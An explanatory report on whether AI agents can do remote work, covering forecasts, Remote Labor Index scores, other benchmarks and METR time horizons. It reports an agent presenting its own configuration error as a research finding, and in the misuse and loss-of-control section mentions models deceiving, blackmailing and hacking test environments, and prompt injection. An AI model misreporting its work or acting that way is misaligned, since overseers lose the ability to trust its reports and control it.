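# AI agents as remote workers on the internet: what they can do, how fast, at what scale, and the risks of misuse and loss of control

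## What is the claim about AI models doing remote work?

The claim is that AI agents can do, or soon will do, whatever a remote worker does, but faster and in far greater numbers, because one organisation can run many copies of the same model at once. Remote work is paid work that a person can do entirely through a computer and a network connection. An AI agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, uses a tool to carry it out, receives the result and chooses again, until it finishes the task or someone stops it.

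Suppose a shop owner who wants a catalogue hires an AI agent instead of a freelancer, and sends it a one-page brief, a spreadsheet of products and a folder of photographs. The agent reads the brief, opens the spreadsheet on a virtual desktop, and finds that two products have no dimensions, so it looks them up on the manufacturer's website. It then crops the photographs, lays out the pages, exports a file, checks it, and fixes a heading that runs off the page. It sends back the catalogue with a note about a price it could not confirm. Whether agents finish such jobs to a professional standard has to be tested, and *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) set out to measure how far AI automates remote work.

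The model in this example is a program, trained on very large amounts of text and images, that takes in text and images and produces text. It cannot open a spreadsheet on its own. The software around the model, called the scaffold, turns it into an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a request to run a command or click a point on the screen. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result, often a new screenshot, to what the model reads before its next step. The same model can therefore do well or badly at the catalogue depending on its scaffold. For example, without a tool for viewing the exported page, it will not find the heading that runs off the edge.

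Network access is what the agent can reach online. The operator, the person or company that runs the agent, can give it no access, limit it to approved sites, or let it use the open internet. With no access, the agent has to leave the two dimensions blank. With access to approved sites, it can read the manufacturer's page. On the open internet, it can also write to the manufacturer, pay for a typeface and order the print run. An operator may also keep the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to stop its actions from affecting anything outside, though most useful jobs require at least some outside access.

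### How proponents state it

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a company that builds AI models. His definition of "powerful AI", which Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, set out in 2024, is the fullest version of the claim. It has six parts:

- The model is more intelligent than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, from biology and mathematics to programming and writing.
- It has every interface open to a person who works virtually: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access. Through these it can act online, order materials, direct experiments and give instructions to people, all with more skill than the most capable humans.
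- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and completes them by itself, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, and it takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where the physical world or slow software holds it up.
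- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or together, as human colleagues do.

Amodei summarizes his definition as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in 2026. In his 2024 essay, he wrote that such a system could arrive as early as 2026. In the later essay, he wrote that it could be one to two years away or much further, so his earliest date has slipped by about a year. Amodei runs a company that sells these models, and he concedes in the 2024 essay that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise their own technology.

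The definition sets a much higher standard than remote work requires. A bookkeeper or a catalogue designer doesn't need to outthink a Nobel laureate, so an agent that matched ordinary professionals would already be a remote worker in the usual sense. The modest claim is that agents can do ordinary online jobs to a professional standard, and the ambitious claim is that they will outdo the best people at everything that can be done on a computer. Evidence for the modest claim does not establish the ambitious one. Even if only the modest claim is true, the consequences could be large, because an agent doesn't need to be a genius to work fast or be copied.

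Jacob Steinhardt put numbers on this before Amodei did. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), he extended the trends of the time to a hypothetical model of 2030. He based his estimate of the number of copies on the fact that an organisation that has trained a model still has the computers it used, and running a model takes far less computing than training it. His example is GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The computing used to train it could also have run 9 × 10¹¹ forward passes, each of which produces one token, a word or a piece of one. Steinhardt assumes that people think at 380 words a minute and that a word is 1.33 tokens, which makes about 505 tokens a minute. At that speed, producing 9 × 10¹¹ tokens would take about 1.8 billion minutes, or roughly 3,400 years, so the organisation could have run 3,400 copies at human speed for a year. For 2030 he projected 1.8 million years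 of work, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. Each of these years is 8,760 hours of unbroken thinking, equal to more than four years of full-time employment.

His median guess for speed was 5 times the human rate, with a range from 0.5 to 20 times. An operator can also run fewer copies at a higher speed. In the scheme he describes, the operator replaces k³ copies with one that runs k² times as fast. With k = 5, one copy running 25 times as fast replaces 125 copies. This raises the model's speed from 5 to 125 times the human rate but cuts total output to a fifth.

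Steinhardt cautioned that the model he described would be a "sped-up worker" rather than a sped-up human, because its skills would differ from a person's. It would be better at some hard things and worse at some easy ones. He also guessed that it would run for only several human-equivalent days, or several hours at five times human speed, before someone had to reset or steer it.

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave the idea its best-known name, the "drop-in remote worker". He expected an agent that a company could take on much as it takes on a new hire (Aschenbrenner, 2024). He based this on two trends: computing power for training and the efficiency of algorithms were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year (a factor of about 3.2), which together make roughly a tenfold gain each year. He also counted gains from "unhobbling", or turning a chatbot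 into an agent. In his comparison, four years of such progress had taken models from the level of a preschooler to that of a bright high-school student, and he thought another jump of that size by 2027 would make artificial general intelligence "strikingly plausible". Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the argument rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The comparison with schoolchildren is one of the weaker parts of the argument, because even a steady trend in computing power doesn't determine what the resulting model will be able to do in an office.

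The three forecasts differ most on supervision. Steinhardt's model needs a person every few hours, Amodei's can work alone for weeks, and a worker that a firm can drop in must be closer to Amodei's. Much of the claim's economic importance depends on this difference, because a million copies that need frequent steering would also need a very large number of people to steer them.

### Competence, speed, numbers and reach

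The claim has four parts that need separate evidence. Competence is whether the agent's work is good enough to pay for throughout a real job. Speed is how long the agent takes. Scale is how many copies an organisation can run and afford. Reach is which sites, accounts, machines and people the agent can affect.

A system can have any of these without the others. In April 2023 Steinhardt measured OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo at 1,200 words a minute, about three times the human rate of thought, and the more capable GPT-4 at 370, slightly below the human rate. GPT-3 could have run in thousands of copies, but none could have produced the shop owner's catalogue. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, had superhuman competence in its own domain and needed no reach. A computer worm has copies and reach on a huge scale but can't do a job.

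The parts also limit one another. Suppose the catalogue takes a person ten hours, six of them spent waiting for the manufacturer to reply. If an agent does the other four hours of work a hundred times faster, the job still takes just over six hours, so it goes less than twice as fast. Amodei lists communication with people and existing software among the things that intelligence cannot speed up, along with missing data, legal constraints and the pace of physical experiments. He expects intelligence to find ways around many of these over time, but not all.

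Running many copies of a model helps only where the work divides into pieces that the copies can do in parallel. Because all the copies have the same parameters, an improvement to one can pass to the others at once, which Steinhardt counts as an advantage. But a mistake that comes from the model itself is also likely to appear in every copy, so one copy is poor at checking another's work.

Reach depends largely on what the operator permits, and it affects the risks more than the other three do. Steinhardt quotes the computer scientist Percy Liang, who said in February 2023 that a chatbot that only replies poses limited risks, and that an assistant that answers email and acts for its user would pose much greater ones.

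### How much work is remote?

The usual starting point is *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020), a study from the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. It applied fifteen tests to nearly 1,000 occupations from O*NET, a US government database of what jobs involve. An occupation was ruled out for remote work if, for example, its workers mostly walk or run, wear protective equipment most of the time, or use email less than once a month. Dingel and Neiman found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs pay 46% of all wages. The share is 100% for computing occupations and zero for construction. It is also lower in poorer countries, at under 25% in Mexico and Turkey compared with over 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom.

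The figure is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. Dingel and Neiman call it an upper bound because their tests exclude only jobs with features that clearly rule out working from home. The tests count 98% of teachers as able to work from home, and reversing that one judgement would lower the total by about six percentage points. They also count childcare workers and couriers as able to work from home but exclude travel agents and tax preparers, so they make errors in both directions. Wiebe (2025), in *How many jobs can be done remotely?*, moved the thresholds by half a point on the five-point survey scale and got 25% with the stricter version and 59% with the more lenient one.

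Tasks are a better unit than whole jobs for assessing how much remote work AI could do. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* used GPT-4o to label every task in O*NET, with a human check of a small sample, and classed 34% of tasks as remote. Only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks classed as remote, and only 18% had all of their top three. If these labels are roughly right, few jobs are fully remote, so an agent would take over parts of many jobs well before it could fill many positions.

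The share of people who work remotely is a separate measure. Axios' *Remote work continues to thrive* (2026) reports that 24% of US workers did some or all of their work at home in 2019 and 34% in 2022, with little change since. In *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space* (2026), Hansen, Lambert and colleagues used a language model to analyze nearly 600 million job advertisements in five English-speaking countries and concluded that the shift to remote work has lasted. They count any advertisement that offers at least one remote day a week, so their figures can include jobs that still require physical presence.

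These figures measure where people work or could work, not automation. A task that someone can do at home may still require judgement that agents lack, a professional licence, or a client's trust in a particular person. Amodei's definition also has agents directing people and equipment, so they could influence work that these figures omit because no survey would class it as remote.

The work that agents cannot do also limits the economic value of the work they can do. Epoch AI models this with a standard production function, Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where Y is output, A is the level of technology, R is remote labour, N is all other labour and α is the weight of remote labour. The parameter ρ determines how easily one kind of labour replaces the other, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). In the pessimistic case, σ is 0.5, so ρ is −1. If R and N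 both start at 1, even an unlimited supply of remote labour then multiplies output by only 1/(1 − α), which is about 1.5 when α is 0.34. Epoch AI also assumes that half of the displaced remote workers move to other jobs, which raises N by about a quarter, so that output nearly doubles overall. In the optimistic case, with σ at 10 and 100 to 1,000 times as many remote workers, output grows more than tenfold. Both cases assume that agents do all remote tasks, which is disputed.

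### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that an AI system causes at a person's direction. Loss of control is when AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. Amodei makes a similar distinction with a thought experiment in which a country of 50 million geniuses suddenly appears. One worry is what the country itself intends, and another is that it has no intentions of its own and could work for terrorists or a dictator.

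The abilities that make an agent useful also contribute to the risks of misuse and loss of control. An agent that can research a supplier, write a convincing email, open an account and make a payment is useful to a shop owner, but just as useful to a fraudster, who could use it to run thousands of conversations at once. An agent could also use these abilities to continue a task after its operator wanted it to stop.

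Misuse begins with a person's intention, and the agent may be working as its developer designed it, whereas loss of control would begin in the model or in the way people set it up. Amodei describes training as closer to growing something than to building it, and he lists deception, blackmail and cheating by hacking software environments among the behaviours that researchers have already seen. He rejects both the view that models trained to follow instructions could not turn dangerous unprompted and the view that training must produce a drive for power, which he calls a vague conceptual argument that people mistake for proof. He thinks that training is unpredictable, that some of the resulting behaviour will be persistent and harmful, and that this matters more as models grow more capable.

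Misuse and loss of control also need different remedies. Developers guard against misuse with refusal training, filters and account checks that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. These do little about an agent that goes wrong during a harmless job, because there is no harmful request to refuse. That problem requires better training and testing, monitoring, and a reliable way to stop the agent. Reducing one danger can worsen the other. An agent that obeyed every instruction would be easy for its operator to control, but it would also obey instructions to do harm. Limits on network access are among the few measures that help with both dangers, but they also make the agent less useful.

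Some cases fall between misuse and loss of control. In prompt injection, someone places text where an agent will read it, to make the agent follow their instructions instead of the operator's. The attacker is misusing the agent, though to the operator it looks out of control. An unsanctioned action, meaning anything an agent does outside the scope its operator allowed, is not yet loss of control if the operator can notice it, stop the agent and repair the damage at a reasonable cost.

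## Which remote jobs can AI agents finish on their own?

AI agents can finish some freelance jobs in audio, design, writing, data work and programming without help, but most of their work still isn't good enough for a client to pay for. The most direct evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a set of freelance projects that Mazeika and colleagues assembled in 2025. The best agent matched the paid professional on 2.5% of these projects in October 2025 and on 15.8% in July 2026. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model, though it is less clear how that score came about.

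### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, built the index mostly from work that clients had already paid for. They started with the 64 categories of work on the freelance marketplace Upwork and dropped those that a standard test couldn't handle. They then recruited 358 experienced freelancers and collected 550 samples of past work, at an average of $41 each. After checking and cleaning, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including a few that they found elsewhere online or commissioned.

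Each project includes a brief, input files, the professional's finished work, the hours it took and the price. The median project took 11.5 hours. The mean was 28.9 hours because a few projects took far longer, some more than 100 hours. The median price was $200 and the mean was $633. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes some of the ten public projects. One required a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Another required an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments, which took 30 hours.

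The test has four steps:

1. The agent receives the brief, the input files and a list of the file formats that the judges can open.
2. It works alone, with access to the web, and hands in one set of files. It cannot ask the client a question or show a draft.
3. Human judges open its files next to the professional's and give a mark from 1 to 3. A 1 means that a reasonable client would reject the work. A 2 means that the client would accept it and that it meets the brief as well as the professional's work does. A 3 means that it is also better overall.
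4. Three judges mark each project independently, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3.

The judges look at the work as a whole. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall below a professional standard.

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the page with the public leaderboard, reports 94.4% agreement between the judges, but judges agree easily when nearly every project fails. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, compared with about half the time if each passed 41%. High agreement at today's higher scores would therefore be much better evidence that the marking is reliable.

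The choice of projects also affects the score. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, such as local photography, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a site's search ranking. They also excluded work that requires contact with a client, such as tutoring or customer service, and work that judges could not view in a web browser, such as back-end programming. Excluding client contact makes the test easier for agents, because much remote work consists of finding out what a client wants, but excluding back-end programming makes it harder, because programming is one of the things agents do best. Brand and Burnham note that the need to inspect results by eye or ear has tilted the index towards multimedia work. An automation rate of 40% therefore does not mean that agents can do 40% of all remote work.

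The automation rate also gives a cheap logo the same weight as a $10,000 project, so Mazeika and colleagues add a second measure, dollars earned, which is the total price of the projects an agent completes, out of a possible $143,991. A third measure, "autoflation", is the percentage by which the total bill would fall if clients used the cheapest successful option for each project, whether a person or an agent. They also compare agents using Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Elo scores were useful at first for telling agents apart, because the early agents all failed almost every project and each project is worth only 0.42 percentage points of the automation rate.

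### The scores up to July 2026

The best agent at launch was Manus, a general-purpose commercial agent, which completed six of 240 projects (2.5%). By February 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, running in the company's Cowork scaffold, had completed ten (4.17%). A larger jump came in July, when the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave results for three newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 15 projects (6.3%), Anthropic's Opus 4.8 completed 20 (8.3%) and Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 38 (15.8%). Early that month, the newsletter Import AI (2026) had reported 16.1% for Fable 5, but the Center for AI Safety's page now gives 15.8%.

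If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, the 95% margin of error on Fable 5's score would be about 4.6 percentage points either way. A gap of one or two projects between models could easily be due to chance, but the rise from six projects to 38 is much too large for that.

### Better models or better scaffolds?

The test conditions changed over the same period, so the rise is not due to better models alone. According to Brand and Burnham, agents in the first round had one hour for each project and a budget of $30. Their machines ran Linux, which does not support programs such as Photoshop, and came with little of the software the jobs required. One of the scaffolds also steered agents towards a separate video model, Veo 3, which often gets lettering wrong, so an agent could fail a video project because of Veo 3's errors.

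The organisers later installed more software and extended the time limit considerably. They told Brand and Burnham that they had made these changes before testing Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which still completed only nine projects (3.75%). Extra time and software alone seem to have done little for models of that generation.

In July the Center for AI Safety changed several more things at once. It ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, scaffolds programmers use every day, and added a tool for viewing the screen, clicking and typing. Each agent had up to 24 hours, a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor when the job needed one. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

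The Center for AI Safety also added a worker-critic loop. One agent does the job, and a second inspects the result as a demanding client would, by opening the files, taking screenshots and comparing them with the brief. The first agent then revises its work, and the two repeat this until the critic accepts the work or the budget runs out. The loop helps compensate for agents' common tendency to overrate their own work. A critic can help even if it runs on the same model, because it's easier to spot a heading that runs off the page than to lay the page out correctly. The Center for AI Safety reports that the loop improves results, but doesn't say by how much.

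The fairest comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, because both ran in Claude Code with the same desktop, time limit and loop. Fable 5 completed 18 more projects than Opus 4.8, and most of this gain probably comes from the model. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but the Center for AI Safety set both budgets so that few projects would reach them. The rise from ten projects for Opus 4.6 to 20 for Opus 4.8 is harder to explain, because both the model and the set-up changed. Running Opus 4.6 under the July conditions would show how much each contributed.

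Whether the model or the scaffold improved matters for forecasts, though not to a client who wants a job done. Developers can raise a time limit from one hour to 24 only once, but anyone who extends a trend line through all the scores is assuming that gains from such changes will continue.

### Success and failure by type of work

In 2025, AI agents succeeded mainly at a few kinds of creative and office work. Scale AI lists creating sound effects, separating a singer's voice from a recording, making logos and advertising images, writing reports and retrieving data. A specialised tool can largely do several of these jobs in one step, so the agent only needs to choose the tool and check the output.

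Most of the failed projects had basic quality problems. Scale AI found amateurish work in 45.6% of them, such as childlike drawings. Another 35.7% were incomplete, with missing files or videos that stopped early, and 17.6% had technical faults such as empty or corrupt files. In 14.8%, parts of the work were inconsistent, such as a house that changed shape between views. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a project could fail in several ways.

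The three projects that the Center for AI Safety published in July show how much newer models have improved. In the first, a client wants a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with its rectangular emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut, which is pointed at both ends. The client also wants photorealistic images of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but on close inspection the prongs that hold the stone were so crude and rounded that a jeweller would have to redo them.

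The floor-plan project starts with a scanned official plan of a property, photographs and measurements. The client wants a clean plan with dimensions, some furniture options, and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. The newer models drew more accurate plans and more detailed 3D models, and Fable 5 did best. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but made it with an image generator instead of rendering its 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who approved the picture and passed the model to a builder would discover the problem later, at greater expense.

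In the third project, a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, the newer models produced smoother movement that matched the voice-over better. According to the Center for AI Safety, a client would still not accept any of Fable 5's three deliverables as finished work.

The length of a job is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. The Center for AI Safety found that success on RLI did not fall as the human working time rose, which is a problem for forecasts based on time horizons (the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate). Agents could finish some digital art and programming jobs in minutes, where a person would need hours. They still could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Both tasks depend on following sound or action closely as it happens, and skill at producing files helps little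 with that.

### Why automated judges overrated the newest models

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an AI judge. The judge was itself an agent, which opened both sets of files, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the work. The researchers set its pass mark using four older agents, adjusting a single threshold until the judge passed about 3% of their projects, close to the 3.3% that people had passed. They then used it on two models that it had never seen:

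| Model | Human judges | Automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | about 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | about 2.3 times |

The main reason is that judging these projects takes the same skills as doing them. To notice that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture doesn't match its 3D model, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and rotate the model. Agents are still weak at operating such programs, so an automated judge is likely to look only at the picture and pass it.

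The calibration probably made this worse. The older agents often handed in obviously bad work, such as a truncated video or an empty file, which a judge can reject without much skill. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, so more of their remaining faults are found only by careful inspection, and a pass mark that worked for the older agents is too lenient for them.

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human results did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match). It can therefore show which of two agents is better, but not how many jobs either can finish. The same caution applies to any high score for a new model when another model did the grading.

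### Does Fable 5.2 really complete 41.3% of projects?

*Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a model it released in November 2026, reports the highest RLI score. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or 99 of the 240 projects, compared with 21.3% for Opus 5.5, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. The 95% margin of error for Fable 5.2 is about six points either way, so its score on a fresh set of similar projects could plausibly fall between 35% and 47%. Sampling error alone cannot explain its lead of 48 projects over Opus 5.5.

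The larger uncertainty is who marked the work and under what conditions. Scale AI's staff run the human judging for the public leaderboard, and developers can ask them to evaluate a model, but Anthropic does not say on its page whether they judged Fable 5.2. Anthropic also gives no scaffold, time limit or budget there, and refers readers to the model's system card, a technical document, for its methods. It does say that its models ran with their safeguards on and that scores reflect each model's highest effort setting unless marked otherwise. The RLI score for Fable 5.2 is labelled "High effort", so it apparently came from a setting below the maximum.

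The public leaderboard can't be used to check the figure because, after the July update, it had no entry for any of the four models in Anthropic's table. Fable 5 was in first place with 15.80%. Epoch AI takes its RLI results from the public leaderboards, so they aren't a second measurement. It rates the benchmark "Not enough info".

If an automated judge produced the 41.3%, and it was as lenient as the one the Center for AI Safety tested, the true rate would be between 14% and 18%. The other scores in the table make this unlikely. The same correction would reduce Fable 5.1's score to between 6% and 8%, about half of what human judges gave its predecessor, Fable 5. All four scores also correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240. Because 230 of the projects are private, this suggests that Anthropic had help from the people who hold them. Still, an automated judge with a pass mark based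 on recent models could score Fable 5.1 correctly and Fable 5.2 too high, the same error that the July experiment found.

A modest improvement in each part of an agent's work can cause a sudden jump in the automation rate, because work that is nearly good enough still counts as a failure. Suppose that a project passes only if the agent meets ten requirements, and that it meets each one independently with the same probability. If that probability is 84%, about 17% of projects pass. If it is 92%, about 43% pass. Anthropic's table has a possible example of such an improvement. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work marked item by item, Fable 5.2 scored 66.1%, up from 61.5% for Fable 5.1.

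The page also describes Fable 5.2 as Anthropic's best model for 3D, hardware and motion design, and RLI contains a lot of such work. Its score for reading charts without tools rose from 44.8% to 73.4%, and better vision should also help it find faults in its own drawings. But GPT-6 Astra scored 71.0% on the same chart test and only 20.8% on RLI, so better vision cannot fully explain Fable 5.2's RLI result.

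Human judges employed by the benchmark's developers found a rate of about 16% for July 2026. Anthropic reported rates of around 20% for several models a few months later, which is a plausible increase. The 41.3% figure may well be correct, but it applies to one model and is less reliable than the others until an account of the judging is published.

### How GDPval, APEX-Agents and OSWorld 2 compare

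The share of work that agents can finish depends heavily on which tasks a test includes. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham compared RLI with two other tests of professional work, OpenAI's GDPval and Mercor's APEX-Agents. Mercor recruits experts to help train and test AI models.

| | RLI | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Past freelance projects | Written by experts in 44 occupations | Written by bankers, consultants and lawyers |
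| Number of tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Usual output | Images, video, audio, 3D models | Office documents | Short text answers |
| Material supplied | Only what the job needs | Only what the job needs | Many irrelevant files as well |
| Grading | Experts compare agent with professional | Experts compare agent with professional | An AI model checks a list of facts |
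| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

Opus 4.6 had the best score on both RLI (4%) and APEX-Agents (30%), so the gap comes from the tests rather than the models. Brand and Burnham attribute the low RLI score to longer jobs and to AI models' general weakness with images, sound and video.

On GDPval, experts choose between the agent's work and a professional's, but they don't have to judge whether a client would accept either. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%, which together make up its 74% score. In a typical task, the agent acts as an account manager at a medical equipment company and prepares a quote from a price list, following international standards that it has to look up. More than half of the tasks depend on web research, and these can become easier as they age. For example, one task requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half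 of 2025, and an agent can now read what happened.

APEX-Agents is closer to messy office work. In one task, the agent has to work out what shareholders would gain if a company became a property investment trust, using a folder that also holds files about unrelated companies. The agent has no web access. AI models also helped make the tasks harder, so a 30% score may understate how well agents do ordinary work of this kind. Using an AI grader is less of a concern here than on RLI, because checking whether an answer contains a particular number is much easier than inspecting a 3D model.

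OpenAI has since moved to an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the company said GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. Without a starting score, that gain doesn't show how many assignments the model completes. The launch also included a more informative reliability result on AA-AnalystAgent, which uses real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of its questions correctly on all five attempts. It failed at least once on the rest, so an employer relying on a single attempt would still have to check the answers.

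OSWorld 2 tests how well an agent operates a computer, a skill that jobs require, rather than whether it can finish a job. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and Fable 5.1 scored 72.9%, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). In November Anthropic reported 89.3% for Fable 5.2, but it used only the offline tasks of a revised version, OSWorld 2.1, and gave partial credit. Fable 5.1 scores 83.5% on that version, almost 11 points more than in September, so most of the apparent progress comes from the change of test. Fable 5.1 could handle nearly three-quarters of the computer tasks in September's test, but it completed fewer than one in five of the freelance projects in RLI.

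Scores drop again on work that specialists find hard. GDPx, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where the firm expects advanced AI to be most valuable, including chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 at 16.4%. Safety filters block some of the tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, so these scores understate what the models could do without the filters, but the filters also limit what paying customers get.

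Brand and Burnham conclude that even an agent with a near-perfect score on RLI, GDPval or APEX-Agents would not be the "drop-in" worker that Aschenbrenner predicted. In all three benchmarks, the agent gets one complete set of instructions and submits one set of results, whereas an employee spends much of the day working out what people want and responding to comments. Brand and Burnham expect high-scoring agents to change jobs the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time on the work itself and more on planning, delegating and checking.

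### Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work

In its Epoch Automation Reports, Epoch AI tries to get closer to an actual job by testing agents on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as analysing data, designing graphics and planning research. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 of these tasks (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The agents had to gather the background themselves and meet the standard Epoch AI sets for its staff.

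In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. They stress that 65% is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. It also doesn't mean agents are 65% of the way to doing the job, since the requirements they meet may be the easy ones.

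Agents did better on clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. This mistake is worse than a missing file, because a reader who didn't check the set-up would believe the result.

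The graphics task showed a similar weakness. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style, but it put too much information in its chart, while a human designer made a simple one that was easy to read. Nobody had written down how much to leave out, and the agent did not infer it from the examples.

A second round in November included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, even though these two led Epoch AI's index of general AI capabilities. This is compatible with Fable 5.2's 41.3% on RLI because a freelance brief contains most of what the worker needs, while an Epoch AI employee also has to know the organisation's methods, readers and taste. The sample is tiny and comes from one research organisation with high standards, so it is weak evidence about how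 well the models would do bookkeeping or customer support.

Epoch AI's choice of tasks also makes agents look slightly worse than they are. It removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks that agents master, the average score could stay below 100% even as agents take over more of the job.

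## Do test results carry over to real workplaces?

Test results carry over only partly to real workplaces. In tests, the best agents complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person around 16 hours. Inside OpenAI and Google, agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes or less. The two figures are for different success rates and different kinds of task, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

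### How METR calculates a time horizon

Most of the test figures come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The agent may take much less time than the person.

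METR finds the horizon in four steps:

1. It collects tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures or estimates how long each one takes a skilled person.
2. It gives the tasks to an agent, and a program scores the results.
3. It fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates, which has the form p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task and h is the 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
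4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter measure.

The time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two numbers imply a β of about 0.58, and the same curve gives a 95% horizon of about two minutes. The curve is a rough guide at such high success rates, but Epoch AI points out that real tasks often require success rates of 95% or more.

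### What "at least 16 hours" means

In May 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its 50% horizon, the task length at which a model fails half the time, at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR described this as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. METR needs plenty of tasks that a model fails to estimate its horizon, but only 5 of its 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours. With only five, one more success or failure changes the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. METR therefore treats values above 16 hours as unreliable.

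The shortage of long tasks was already a problem before Mythos. In January, METR (2026) had increased its tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the interval around Opus 4.6's estimated 12-hour horizon still ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that Mythos exhausted METR's tasks only at the 50% success threshold. The same tasks can still separate good models from better ones if METR requires a success rate of 80% or 95%.

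METR compares the time horizon to what a "low-context" person could do, such as a new hire or an internet contractor. It warns that an 8-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do what a professional who knows the job well does in eight hours. Freelancers are often low-context workers, so this caveat matters less when comparing agents with freelancers than with permanent staff.

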